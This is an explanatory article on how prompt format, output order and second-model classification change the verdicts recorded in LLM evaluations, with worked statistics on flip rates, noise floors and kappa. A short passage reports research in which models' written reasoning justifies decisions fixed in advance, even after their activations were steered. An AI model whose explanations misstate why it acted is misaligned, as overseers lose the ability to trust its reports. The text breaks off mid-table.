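# How forced choice, output format and second-model classification change the verdicts recorded in LLM evaluations

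## How a model's answer becomes a verdict

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. To learn how a model judges, researchers give it a set of cases and record one category for each, such as who is to blame, which option is right, or how urgently a patient needs care. That category is the verdict. Researchers then compare verdicts between models or with human answers, and readers commonly take the result as a fact about the model.

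To get a verdict from a model, someone writes a prompt around the case, the model generates a reply, and some procedure turns the reply into a category. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this kind of work in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* and sorted its methods into four stages: input, model, output and evaluation. They warn that different choices at these stages can give inconsistent results, and that people who apply the methods sometimes overlook this.

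### One post, five possible verdicts

The Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" is a large source of everyday cases for researchers. Its users describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong, and commenters answer with a fixed set of abbreviations. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) put 2,939 of these posts to four models and translated the abbreviations into five categories of blame.

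| Verdict | Forum label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator at fault (the study's "Self At Fault") | YTA | The narrator is to blame |
| Other at fault | NTA | The narrator is not to blame and the other party is |
| All at fault | ESH | Both parties are to blame |
| No one at fault | NAH | Neither party is to blame |
| No Verdict | INFO | The answer assigns no blame |

Each label records both whether the narrator did wrong and whether anyone else did. A model that finds the narrator blameless must still judge the other person before it can choose a label. For some analyses, the study therefore merges the categories into two groups, those that blame the narrator (narrator, all) and those that do not (other, no one).

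In one of the posts, a man writes that he has often seen caffeine give his girlfriend of three years severe anxiety. While he was making himself tea, she asked for an Earl Grey. He asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her out of it. She felt judged, and she worried that she couldn't talk to him if she became anxious later. He asks whether he is the asshole for questioning her decision. Three of the four models returned "No one at fault". The fourth returned "Other at fault", which blames the girlfriend.

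### From the post to the record

The man's post is the case. The rest of the prompt and the rules for the output are the format, which covers the options, their order, the position of the instructions, and the syntax the reply must follow. In the study's standard format, the researchers told the model that it was a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas, printed the post, defined the five labels, and asked for one label followed by a one-paragraph explanation. The scaffold is the instructions that tell the model to judge and how to answer. This is a forced choice because the model must pick from a list, even though the list includes a way to decline.

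The model then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one.

The last step, the readout, turns the model's output into a verdict. The study asked for JSON, a machine-readable format with named fields, so that a short program (a parser) can extract the label and record NAH as No one at fault. Other studies ignore the written answer and take the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability at the start of its reply. Ma and colleagues also list pattern matching on the text, keeping only its first line, training a small model on hand-labelled answers, and asking another LLM to classify the answers.

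Classification by a second model matters most when researchers use an open prompt, which contains only the post. The first model replies much as it would to a user, often with several paragraphs of sympathy and advice, and the classifier then assigns the reply a category. The instructions that van Nuenen and Sachdeva print for forced choice and for classification define INFO differently. In the forced choice, INFO is the label for a post that leaves out details needed to judge it. In the classifier's instructions for the same type of post, INFO is the label for a reply that offers advice or a summary without any moral judgment. Both are recorded as No Verdict, so one column of the results mixes requests for more facts with replies that did not address blame.

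### Three ways the record can change

Suppose a researcher runs the tea post twice and the two records differ. If the post changed, the difference may be a reasonable response to new information. In the study, when the researchers replaced the man's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models moved from No one at fault to Narrator at fault. If the post stayed the same, there are three other explanations.

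Two runs of the same prompt can produce different verdicts because the model's answer is sampled. If a model puts 60% of its probability on "No one at fault" and 40% on "Narrator at fault", two independent runs will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). At 95% and 5%, they will disagree just under 10% of the time. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software choose the most likely token every time, hides this variation without removing the underlying uncertainty.

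Changing the output format can change the model's answer by shifting the probabilities it assigns to each label. If the prompt asks for the explanation first, the model conditions its label on the explanation it has just written. Smaller changes can matter too. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) writes that the single token answering a yes/no question reflects the judgment, the answer word and that word's position on the printed list. If reversing the question changes the result, any of the three could be responsible.

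A classifier can cause a change of verdict to be recorded even when the model has given much the same answer twice. Suppose the model responds to the open prompt by saying that the man's worry is understandable, that his girlfriend decides what she drinks, and that he might ask her what kind of support she wants. One classifier could label this No one at fault, since the reply excuses both people. Another could see only advice and label it No Verdict. A stricter one might read the remark about who decides as criticism of the man and choose Narrator at fault, since the study's instructions allow for criticism expressed sympathetically. If the same model had chosen No one at fault from the list, the second and third labels would each be recorded as a change of verdict. Human readers in the study also disagreed about whether some replies were No one at fault or No Verdict.

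Apparent instability combines all three, counting every disagreement in the record, whatever produced it. The percentages of changed verdicts do not simply add up, because changes can cancel out. A model may move from No one at fault to Other at fault, and a classifier may misread the new answer as No one at fault, so the record shows no change. For numerical scores, Messing splits the variance into parts for items, prompt wording, judge models and repeated runs, which do add up if the underlying effects are independent.

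How much of the variance comes from the answers and how much from the judges depends heavily on the set-up. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a fixed panel of three judge models to score the answers of three other models. Sampling fresh answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as judging the same answers again. By contrast, in Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall estimate, and their disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. These results are compatible because judging the same answers again measures only a judge's random variation. A mistake that a judge makes every time doesn't add to that variation, and can be detected only by comparing the judge with a different judge or a human. The benchmarks also differ in how much room they leave for disagreement,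 and the judges in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* agreed closely.

Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% in the safety analysis, but this figure doesn't show whether answer format matters. Messing required all the prompt variants to keep the same answer format, reasoning that a new format may change how the answer is parsed, or even what the question measures.

### Counting the changes

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases whose recorded verdict differs between two conditions. If 20 of 100 posts get a different category when the explanation comes first, the flip rate is 20% and the agreement is 80%. The flip rate counts every change equally, so a change from "No one at fault" to "Other at fault" counts as much as a change from "No one at fault" to "Narrator at fault", even though only the second changes whether the narrator is found at fault.

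Percentage agreement also flatters any comparison in which one category dominates. If two formats both return Other at fault nearly every time, they will agree on most posts even if their rare exceptions have nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two conditions would agree if each kept its own mix of categories but the categories were assigned to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance. The invented example below has two formats, two categories and 100 posts in each set.

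| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats blame the narrator | 45 | 5 |
| Only format A blames the narrator | 5 | 5 |
| Only format B blames the narrator | 5 | 5 |
| Neither blames the narrator | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The flip rate is 10% in both sets, so the two formats agree on 90% of posts, but kappa is lower in the lopsided set because chance agreement is higher. In the balanced set, each format blames the narrator in half the posts. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the lopsided set, each format blames the narrator in a tenth of the posts. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. At least one format blamed the narrator in 15 posts in the lopsided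 set, but both did so in only 5 of them.

Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it can be zero even when two reviewers almost always agree. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 rewritten dilemmas. One question was whether each rewrite had altered the intended feature, and one reviewer answered yes every time while the other did so 98 times. They agreed on 98% of the dilemmas, but the agreement expected by chance was also 98%, so kappa was 0.00. When asked whether the core conflict had survived, both said yes to all 100, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. These results don't show that the reviewers were guessing, since kappa is uninformative when nearly all the answers are the same. A published kappa therefore needs the agreement rate and the category counts beside it.

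Kappa also doesn't correct for sampling noise. The "chance" in its formula is based on the mix of categories, so it doesn't reflect how often a model contradicts itself when the same prompt is repeated. That rate, the noise floor, has to be measured separately.

### What a verdict measures

Researchers disagree about what the verdicts measure. On what might be called the stance view, a model has a judgment about the tea post, and formats distort it to varying degrees. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines an LLM's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" that its judgments reflect across contexts, though it adds that no single static set of numbers captures that structure. Huang's version is easier to test. He accepts that a recorded answer depends on both the respondent and the questionnaire, as survey researchers have long known, but maintains that the two influences can be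 separated. As evidence, he reports that across twenty moral dilemmas, stances taken from free-text decisions correlated with stances from graded ratings at a median of 0.87, and equally well with yes/no answers after he balanced out the effects of wording and order.

On the co-production view, the model and the format produce the verdict together, so there is no undistorted answer and no neutral format. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe moral judgments as "co-produced by narrative form and task scaffolding". Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked models to choose between pairs of countries or outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. On Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task shifted country preferences significantly in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for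 paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. The question with no writing task was often an outlier among the five conditions, and it drew the most hedged language.

Each side can challenge the other's evidence. Huang's free-text condition dropped the answer options but still described two courses of action and asked for a decision, so it kept the part of the scaffold that a defender of co-production would most suspect of shaping the answer. A writing task changes the audience as well as the format, and Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their predictions of what the user expected. The models' broad rankings of outcomes were also similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. The finer ordering changed, as did how much of one outcome a model would trade for another.

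The two views lead to different predictions. If the model has a stance, sets of formats whose biases cancel out should give the same verdict for the same post, and any remaining disagreement should shrink as researchers remove sampling noise and misreadings. If the model and the evaluation method produce the verdict together, systematic differences between formats should remain after those corrections, and an average over formats should depend on which ones the researcher included. A high flip rate on ambiguous posts is consistent with both views, because a small influence can change the verdict when the model is close to evenly split.

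On the stance view, a No Verdict on the tea post is a missing reading that a better question might recover, whereas on the co-production view it is a complete result for a prompt that did not ask for a judgment. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the assumption of a single preference by comparing ratings, forced choices and spontaneous text, with mixed results. The relation between ratings and choices held across all four sets of situations in 10 of 17 usable model configurations. The profile of values carried over more strongly from ratings to forced choices than to spontaneous text, and the position of the options changed the choice rate in every eligible configuration.

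## Setting the baseline before comparing formats

If 20 of 100 verdicts change between two formats, some of the changes may be sampling noise. To find out how many, the researcher first has to repeat the unchanged prompt and measure how often the verdict changes. This noise floor differs between models, and for a single model it differs a great deal between posts.

### Four scales for the same noise

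Take a post on which a model returns "Other at fault" 90% of the time and "No one at fault" 10% of the time. Two separate runs agree if both return the common verdict (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both return the rare one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). They therefore differ 18% of the time. In general, if p is the probability of each verdict:

expected disagreement of two runs = 1 − sum of p²

A flip rate usually compares a single run in each of two formats, so this noise is the baseline for it. Even if a new format left the model's probabilities unchanged, posts like this one would show a flip rate of 18%.

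With three runs, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, so 27% of the time they are not unanimous. The model is no less consistent than before, but the third run adds another chance for the verdicts to differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses another measure, the flip rate, defined as the share of repeated runs that depart from the majority verdict, which here would be 10%.

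| Measure | Formula | Result for a 90/10 post |
|---|---|---|
| One run departs from the usual verdict | 1 − largest p | 10% |
| Two runs differ | 1 − sum of p² | 18% |
| Three runs are not unanimous | 1 − sum of p³ | 27% |
| Fifteen runs are not unanimous | 1 − sum of p¹⁵ | 79% |

A three-run disagreement rate gives a rough two-run rate. When three runs split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, and when all three verdicts differ, every pair disagrees. The two-run rate is therefore between two-thirds of the three-run rate and the full three-run rate. If no item gets more than two different verdicts, it is exactly two-thirds.

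Normalized entropy measures how widely a model spreads its verdicts on a single post:

normalized entropy = −(sum of p × log p) / log(number of categories)

Normalized entropy is 0 if the model always returns the same verdict and 1 if it uses every category equally often. With five categories, a post that gets one verdict in 90% of runs and another in 10% scores 0.20. The score is useful for ranking posts by how much their verdicts vary, but it can't be meaningfully subtracted from a flip rate because it isn't a percentage of changed verdicts.

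### The noise sits in a minority of cases

Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to pick the better of two answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's runs and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority verdict on the same task, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Each model had eight tasks with a rate above 20%, while GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on eight tasks and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Yagubyan takes the average to mean that about one in seven evaluations would change on a re-run. That estimate is too low, since two single runs differ more often than one run differs from the majority. However, the order of the two answers varied at random between runs, so some of the disagreement may come from the order. Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

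Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether a model's verdict is more likely to change after an edit to a post if its verdicts on the unedited post already vary between runs. They measured that variation as the entropy of the verdicts from runs 2 to 15, and counted a flip when the verdict on the edited post differed from run 1. Leaving run 1 out of the entropy calculation matters because an unusual verdict there would otherwise raise both the entropy and the flip count. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. In their fitted model, verdicts flipped after an edit 15% to 25% of the time for posts with an entropy near 0.05, and 35% to 55% of the time for posts at 0.4.

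They conclude that edits tip the ambiguous cases, but sampling could account for much of this. With five categories, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65/35 between two verdicts, and two runs of an unedited post with that split would differ 46% of the time. That is in the middle of the range they predict for edited posts. At an entropy of 0.05, the split is about 98.5/1.5 and two runs would differ only about 3% of the time, so edits appear to add more flips on posts where the verdict looked settled. Fourteen runs give only a rough estimate for any one post, and some of these posts were probably less settled than they looked. Still, the relation between entropy and flips can't by itself show that edits mainly affect ambiguous cases.

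### The Reddit dilemma study

The 2,939 posts date from January to March 2025. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all now one or two generations old. They made eleven edited versions of each post, with instructions to leave the underlying conflict unchanged, and collected 129,156 of a possible 129,316 judgments of the edited texts.

| Family | Edit | Flip rate |
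|---|---|---|
| Surface | Remove a background sentence | 7.9% |
| Surface | Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Surface | Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Persuasion, towards blame | Narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% |
| Persuasion, towards blame | Others think the narrator was wrong | 11.6% |
| Persuasion, towards blame | Narrator admits a pattern | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, away from blame | Narrator asserts innocence | 11.0% |
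| Persuasion, away from blame | Others think the narrator was right | 9.1% |
| Persuasion, away from blame | The other person has done this before | 10.6% |
| Point of view | Neutral first person, without Reddit terms | 21.3% |
| Point of view | Third person | 27.3% |

Across all eleven edits, 12.4% of verdicts changed. The rates by family were 7.5% for surface edits, 10.8% for persuasion and 24.3% for point of view.

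The 24.3% point-of-view figure covers changes to the prompt as well as to the narrator. The models chose from Reddit's abbreviations for the original posts, but the printed prompts for the third-person rewrites offer labels such as "Not_At_Fault" or "Main_At_Fault". Those prompts also drop the opening line that calls the model a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas.

To get a noise floor, the researchers repeated the unedited prompt three times and counted the posts whose verdicts were not all the same. The third column below converts their figures to the lowest possible rate of disagreement between two runs.

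| Model | Noise floor, three runs | Two-run minimum | Surface | Persuasion | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.9% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 6.5% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat surface edits as noise because their 7.5% rate lies within the range of the models' noise floors. On a two-run scale, the average floor could be from 5.5% to 8.3%, so the surface edits may have had a small effect. GPT-4.1's surface rate is nearly double its published noise floor, even without conversion to that scale. The scale also matters for DeepSeek's persuasion result, which is below the three-run floor of 13.4% but above 8.9%, the lowest the floor could be on a two-run scale.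 Only the point-of-view edits exceed the floor by a wide margin for every model.

### Does format matter more than content?

According to the study's abstract, "protocol choices dominate all other factors", where protocol means format. This is based on comparing the 12.4% flip rate for content edits with rates of 22.8% for asking for the explanation first, 22.5% for moving the instructions and 55.0% for removing the structure. The comparison is flawed because these rates come from different sets of posts.

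The content rate covers all 2,939 posts. For the format changes, the researchers drew a sample of 1,200 instances, with 100 unedited texts and 100 texts for each of the eleven edits. All four models judged every instance in every format, and the headline rates use the 100 unedited texts. Those texts consist of 25 posts for each of four verdicts, which GPT-4.1 assigned in a single run.

The balanced sample can be expected to have a higher flip rate than the main experiment because it contains more of the rarer, less stable verdicts. "Other at fault", by far the most stable category, made up 55.6% of baseline verdicts in the main experiment but only a quarter of GPT-4.1's labels in the balanced sample.

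| Baseline verdict | Printed flip rate under content edits | Share of balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% | 25% |
| All at fault | 50.6% | 25% |
| Narrator at fault | 29.8% | 25% |
| Other at fault | 8.9% | 25% |

If those four rates are right, the same content edits would change about 35.8% of verdicts on a balanced sample, which is the average of the four. That is well above the 22.8% and 22.5% for the two format changes that kept the list of options. This estimate reverses the order that the study reports, but it is rough, because GPT-4.1 chose the posts and the other models' verdicts on them need not divide evenly.

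The category rates also cannot describe the same judgments as the 12.4% overall rate. "Other at fault" contributes 0.556 × 8.9%, or about 5 percentage points. Even if every remaining verdict had flipped at 29.8%, the lowest of the other three rates, they would add another 13 points. The total would be at least 18%, unless there was a large group of No Verdict posts that hardly ever changed.

Other figures in the study support the same conclusion. In discussing the tea post, van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the overall flip rate for "No one at fault" as 30.2% instead of 54.0%. For "Narrator at fault", they report about 9% under surface edits, about 9% under persuasion and 42.3% under point-of-view edits. Those rates average about 15% over the eleven edits, about half the printed 29.8%. If both categories use the lower rates, the balanced average falls to about 26%. That is still higher than the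 rates for the two structured format changes, but the difference is small enough that sampling error could reverse the order.

So the study doesn't establish that asking for the explanation first, or moving the instructions, matters more than editing the story. The evidence is stronger for removing the structure, since 55.0% is higher than both estimates for content. But a classifier assigned those verdicts, so some of the changes may be classification errors.

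The study's results for reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before answering, give some direct evidence about the sample. The researchers ran these models only on the 1,200 instances, where surface edits were associated with flip rates of 12.9% to 26.9%. The corresponding rates for the four main models on the full set were 7.1% to 8.2%. A less stable set of posts would produce a gap in this direction, but the difference in models could also explain it.

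Choosing posts by a model's verdicts in a single run also inflates the changes later measured for that model. Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts. For 950 of them, it returns "Other at fault" 95% of the time and "No one at fault" 5% of the time. For the other 50, the probabilities are reversed. One run will label about 95 posts "No one at fault", and half of those labels will be chance departures from the model's usual verdict. If the researcher keeps those 95 posts and runs the identical prompt again, about 50% of the verdicts will change, although the noise floor for the full set is 9.5%. Any new format compared with the original run on these posts would therefore appear to have a large effect. Selecting posts by the majority verdict of several runs, then taking the baseline from a fresh run, avoids most of this problem.

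Van Nuenen and Sachdeva could settle the comparison without running new prompts, by calculating the content flip rate for just the posts in the format sample. Their main experiment already recorded verdicts for the original posts and all the edited versions. They list a repository for code and data, but access to the compiled posts is limited to authorized researchers. An outsider would need only the post identifiers and verdicts to do the calculation.

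### Measuring both changes on the same posts

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much a baseline measured on the same cases can change a conclusion. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 exam-style clinical questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence in each question, without changing the gender, changed 14.1% of the answers. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first rate alone doesn't show gender bias. When they applied paraphrase baselines to an earlier study of how patient demographics and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Their method did detect a gender bias in a separate task, guessing occupations from biographies, so it doesn't erase every effect.

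Repeating the identical prompt gives a noise floor, the rate at which verdicts change through sampling alone. A format change that flips more verdicts than this has had some effect, but a paraphrase baseline is needed to show whether the model is more sensitive to the format than to ordinary rewording. *Framing Matters* (2026) used paraphrases to test three ways of framing a decision. The flip rate was 21.3 percentage points above the paraphrase rate for narration coloured by values, and 8.6 points above it for presenting a different slice of time. More vivid storytelling flipped almost no more decisions than paraphrasing did, so its raw flip rate would have overstated its effect.

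A baseline has to be in the same unit as the effect it is compared with. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) re-ran every baseline with new random draws and measured how far the models' overall choice rates moved. On triage cases, the average shift was 1.1 percentage points, compared with 15.0 points for the influences being tested. That 1.1 is not comparable with the 8.3% noise floor in the Reddit dilemma study, which is a flip rate and so counts every individual change, including changes in opposite directions that would cancel out in an overall choice rate.

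A format comparison also needs a noise floor for both formats, because the new one may be less stable than the old. If p is a verdict's probability in format A and q its probability in format B, then:

expected flip rate between A and B = 1 − sum of p × q

Suppose format A splits two verdicts 90/10 and format B splits them 60/40. The expected flip rate between the formats is 42%. Repeated runs flip 18% of the time under format A and 48% under format B, so the average noise floor is 33% and the excess is 9 points. Measured against format A's floor alone, the new format would seem to account for 24 points, because that comparison ignores the greater noise in format B. The excess over the average floor always equals half the sum of (p − q)² across verdicts, where p and q are a verdict's probabilities under the two formats. It is zero when the formats give identical probabilities and grows as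 the probabilities differ more.

Flip rates can also miss a real change. If a post is split 50/50 between two verdicts in format A, and format B always returns one of them, single runs from the two formats will disagree half the time, which is also how often two runs in format A would disagree. Repeated runs in both formats would reveal the shift. For models that expose their probabilities, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the distributions, which they found much more sensitive than counting flips. Yagubyan's results give a rough guide to how many runs are needed when only the written answers are available. A majority vote took 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, and 15 on the least stable tasks.

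More runs per post do not make up for too few posts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between prediction noise, which comes from sampling the answer, and data noise, which comes from using a limited set of questions. With 100 posts, a flip rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the difference between 20% and 25% for one model could easily be due to the choice of posts. Applying both changes to the same posts helps, since an unusually ambiguous batch will raise both rates. Yang and colleagues test the difference by repeatedly resampling the cases with replacement and recalculating both flip rates on each draw.

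For the Reddit dilemmas, that means running each selected post unchanged at least twice in each format, and then with the content edit in the original format. A balanced sample is a sensible way to get enough of the rare verdicts. The researcher must then weight each category's flip rate by its usual share to estimate the rate on ordinary posts, so that "Other at fault" counts for 55.6% of the total instead of 25%.

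## Asking for the explanation before the verdict

A prompt can ask for a label before or after the reasons for it. The order matters because a language model generates each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. The explanation can't influence a label that comes before it, but the model conditions a label that comes after it on the whole explanation, including anything that appeared there by chance.

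If v is a verdict and e an explanation, the two formats give:

verdict-first: P(v) = P(v | prompt)

explanation-first: P(v) = sum over e of P(e | prompt) × P(v | prompt, e)

Suppose 60% of the explanations a model writes for the post about the girlfriend's Earl Grey excuse both people and 40% criticize the man. After the first kind, the model chooses "No one at fault" 95% of the time, and after the second kind it chooses "Narrator at fault" 95% of the time. Overall, it chooses "No one at fault" in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59% of runs, and two complete runs disagree 48% of the time. Two labels sampled after the same explanation disagree less than 10% of the time. Nearly all the variation therefore comes from differences between explanations, and a researcher who reads the label's probability after a single explanation will see 95% and think the verdict is settled. Sampling several explanations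 per post, and several labels after each, shows where the variation arises.

Asking for the explanation before the verdict can change how often a model gives each verdict, because the two orders use different prompts and the model's probabilities under one need not match those under the other. If both orders drew from the same joint distribution over verdicts and explanations, they would produce the same mix of verdicts.

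Asking for an explanation can change the verdict even when the verdict comes first, because the request is already in the prompt. A study that compares explanation-first and verdict-first answers therefore needs a third condition, which asks for the verdict alone, to separate the effect of the request from the effect of the order.

The argument also applies only to models that write from left to right. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested fact-checking with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that fills in the tokens of a reply over repeated passes. Whether the prompt asked for the verdict or the justification first, LLaDA settled on a verdict within the first few passes, well before it had finished the justification.

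### Whether the explanation gives the real reason

An explanation written before the verdict can influence it, but may still be an inaccurate account of why the model reached that verdict. The model may already have been likely to give the same verdict before it started writing.

Researchers look for such early answers in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe for finding them. The probe averages the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, separately for examples that end in "yes" and in "no", and checks whether the difference between the averages predicts the answer on new examples. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a similar probe on models deciding whether to call an external tool. It sometimes predicted the decision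 before the first token of reasoning. When they shifted the activations toward those associated with the other decision, behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

The result was different for puzzles that take several steps to solve. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe at the end of the prompt recovered the final answer 17.8% of the time, against a chance rate of 18.0%. The paper also distinguishes the final answer from the candidate the model is about to name next, since a probe partway through the reasoning can pick up either. Neither experiment shows whether a verdict on a Reddit post is more like the tool decision, which a model can make at once, or the puzzles, which it has to work through.

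Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had three reasoning models deliberate on the Reddit posts, collected 9,831 deliberations, and had another model annotate nearly all of them. In 58.3%, the deliberation took a side in the first third of the analysis, before considering both parties in a balanced way. Human annotators agreed with the annotating model on this 87% of the time. Much of the later text could be a defence of the early position, although the text doesn't show what produced that position.

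The content of the text matters in at least some settings. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared models that first considered what was morally at stake with models that first did a non-moral task of the same length. In both models tested, moral deliberation moved the chosen action further towards the model's own stated judgment than the other task did, so extra tokens alone don't explain the effect. This comparison doesn't show whether a particular reason in an explanation affected the verdict. A researcher can test that by editing the reason and sampling the verdict again. If calling the man paternalistic led a model to blame him, removing that sentence should make blame less likely.

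### Reversing the order on the Reddit posts

Reversing the order changed 22.8% of verdicts across the four models on the 100 unedited posts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's format sample. The rate was 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21% for GPT-4.1, 27% for DeepSeek V3 and 30% for Qwen2.5-72B. With 100 posts per model, each rate has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, so Claude and Qwen probably differ, but DeepSeek and Qwen may not. An unknown part of each rate is sampling noise, because they measured the noise floor on the full set of posts, and verdicts on this sample are less stable.

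Asking for the explanation first moved verdicts away from blaming one side alone. "All at fault" and "No one at fault" together rose from 15.2% to 20.5%, and verdicts that blamed only the narrator or only the other party fell from 71.0% to 67.2%. These changes are consistent in direction, but the percentages don't add up. In the explanation-first format, they leave 12.3% of verdicts unaccounted for, and No Verdict made up only 0.2% on the unedited posts. The 15.2% also looks low, because GPT-4.1 had assigned half of the sample to those two categories, which alone would contribute 12.5 points to a four-model average. If the figures for one-sided blame are right, the shift was about 4 points instead of 5.

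The printed templates show that the prompts differ in more than order. For the unedited posts, both give the model the same role and define the same five labels in the same words. The verdict-first prompt then asks the model to explain "why you chose this label", whereas the explanation-first prompt asks for an explanation "analyzing the moral situation". The second wording calls for an account of the conflict rather than a defence of one label, which invites the model to consider both people. The verdict-first prompt also asks whether the poster is the asshole before it mentions an explanation, while the explanation-first prompt puts that question after the analysis.

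Some of the shift towards shared blame could come from this wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the shift to the model deliberating before it commits to a verdict, but the task also changes between the templates, so the two effects can't be separated. Using the same request, "analyze the moral situation in one paragraph", in both formats would remove most of this problem.

Such a comparison also depends on the model writing the fields in the requested order. A parser will return the same record whichever field came first, so the raw replies have to be checked. DeepSeek R1, one of the reasoning models in the study, produced errors in 9.5% of explanation-first runs and 0.3% of verdict-first runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that conflicting demands about output order may be the reason.

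### A third condition in a housing survey

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice-only condition that the Reddit comparison lacks. The researchers gave language models the profile of an American resident, including political party and whether the person rented or owned a home, and asked how that person would respond to affordable housing either an eighth of a mile or two miles away. The recorded answers are predictions about a type of person, so the order effect may differ in size when a model gives its own judgment.

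Three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters answered 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats. One asked only for the choice, another asked the model to choose and then explain itself briefly, and the last asked for the short explanation before the choice. Each set contained four questions about support and voting, so each comparison with the choice-only answers covers 360 items.

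| Model | Agreement with choice only, choice first | Agreement with choice only, explanation first | Drop in points | Mean change in score, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | 17.0 | −0.161 |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | 9.1 | −0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | 33.9 | −0.356 |

Qwen's and Gemma's answers were almost the same with the choice alone as with an explanation after it, which also means that sampling noise in those two formats was low. Putting the explanation first changed a fifth of Qwen's answers and over a third of Gemma's, mostly towards less support for the housing. On the scale of 1 to 4, Gemma's average fell by about a ninth of the range.

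Phi-4's results show why the third condition is useful. Its explanation-first answers differed from its choice-only answers in 29.7% of cases, but its choice-first answers also differed in 20.6%. The effect of the order is therefore closer to 9 points than to 30. The experiment did not repeat the choice-only condition, so it can't separate sampling noise from the effect of the request to explain within that 20.6%. Each run also covered all four questions, so an explanation of one answer could have affected the next choice even in the choice-first format.

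The Phi-4 answers also moved in both directions, with 15.3% becoming less supportive and 14.4% more supportive, so its average barely changed.

Cai and colleagues counted the topics in the explanations. When the explanation came first, mentions of distance rose by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi-4 and 14 for Gemma. Gemma had the largest fall in support for housing nearby despite the smallest rise in mentions, while Phi-4 had the largest rise and almost no average change in support. The counts therefore don't show that thinking about distance made the models less supportive. Cai and colleagues treat them as descriptions of the text, not as a measure of internal reasoning.

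### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model generates text before its verdict even in a verdict-first format, so the order of the visible parts might matter less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked how often a model gave the same verdict in all three structured formats: verdict-first, explanation-first, and a version with the instructions in a separate system message.

| Comparison | Same verdict in all three, standard model | Same verdict in all three, reasoning model | Difference in points |
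|---|---|---|---|
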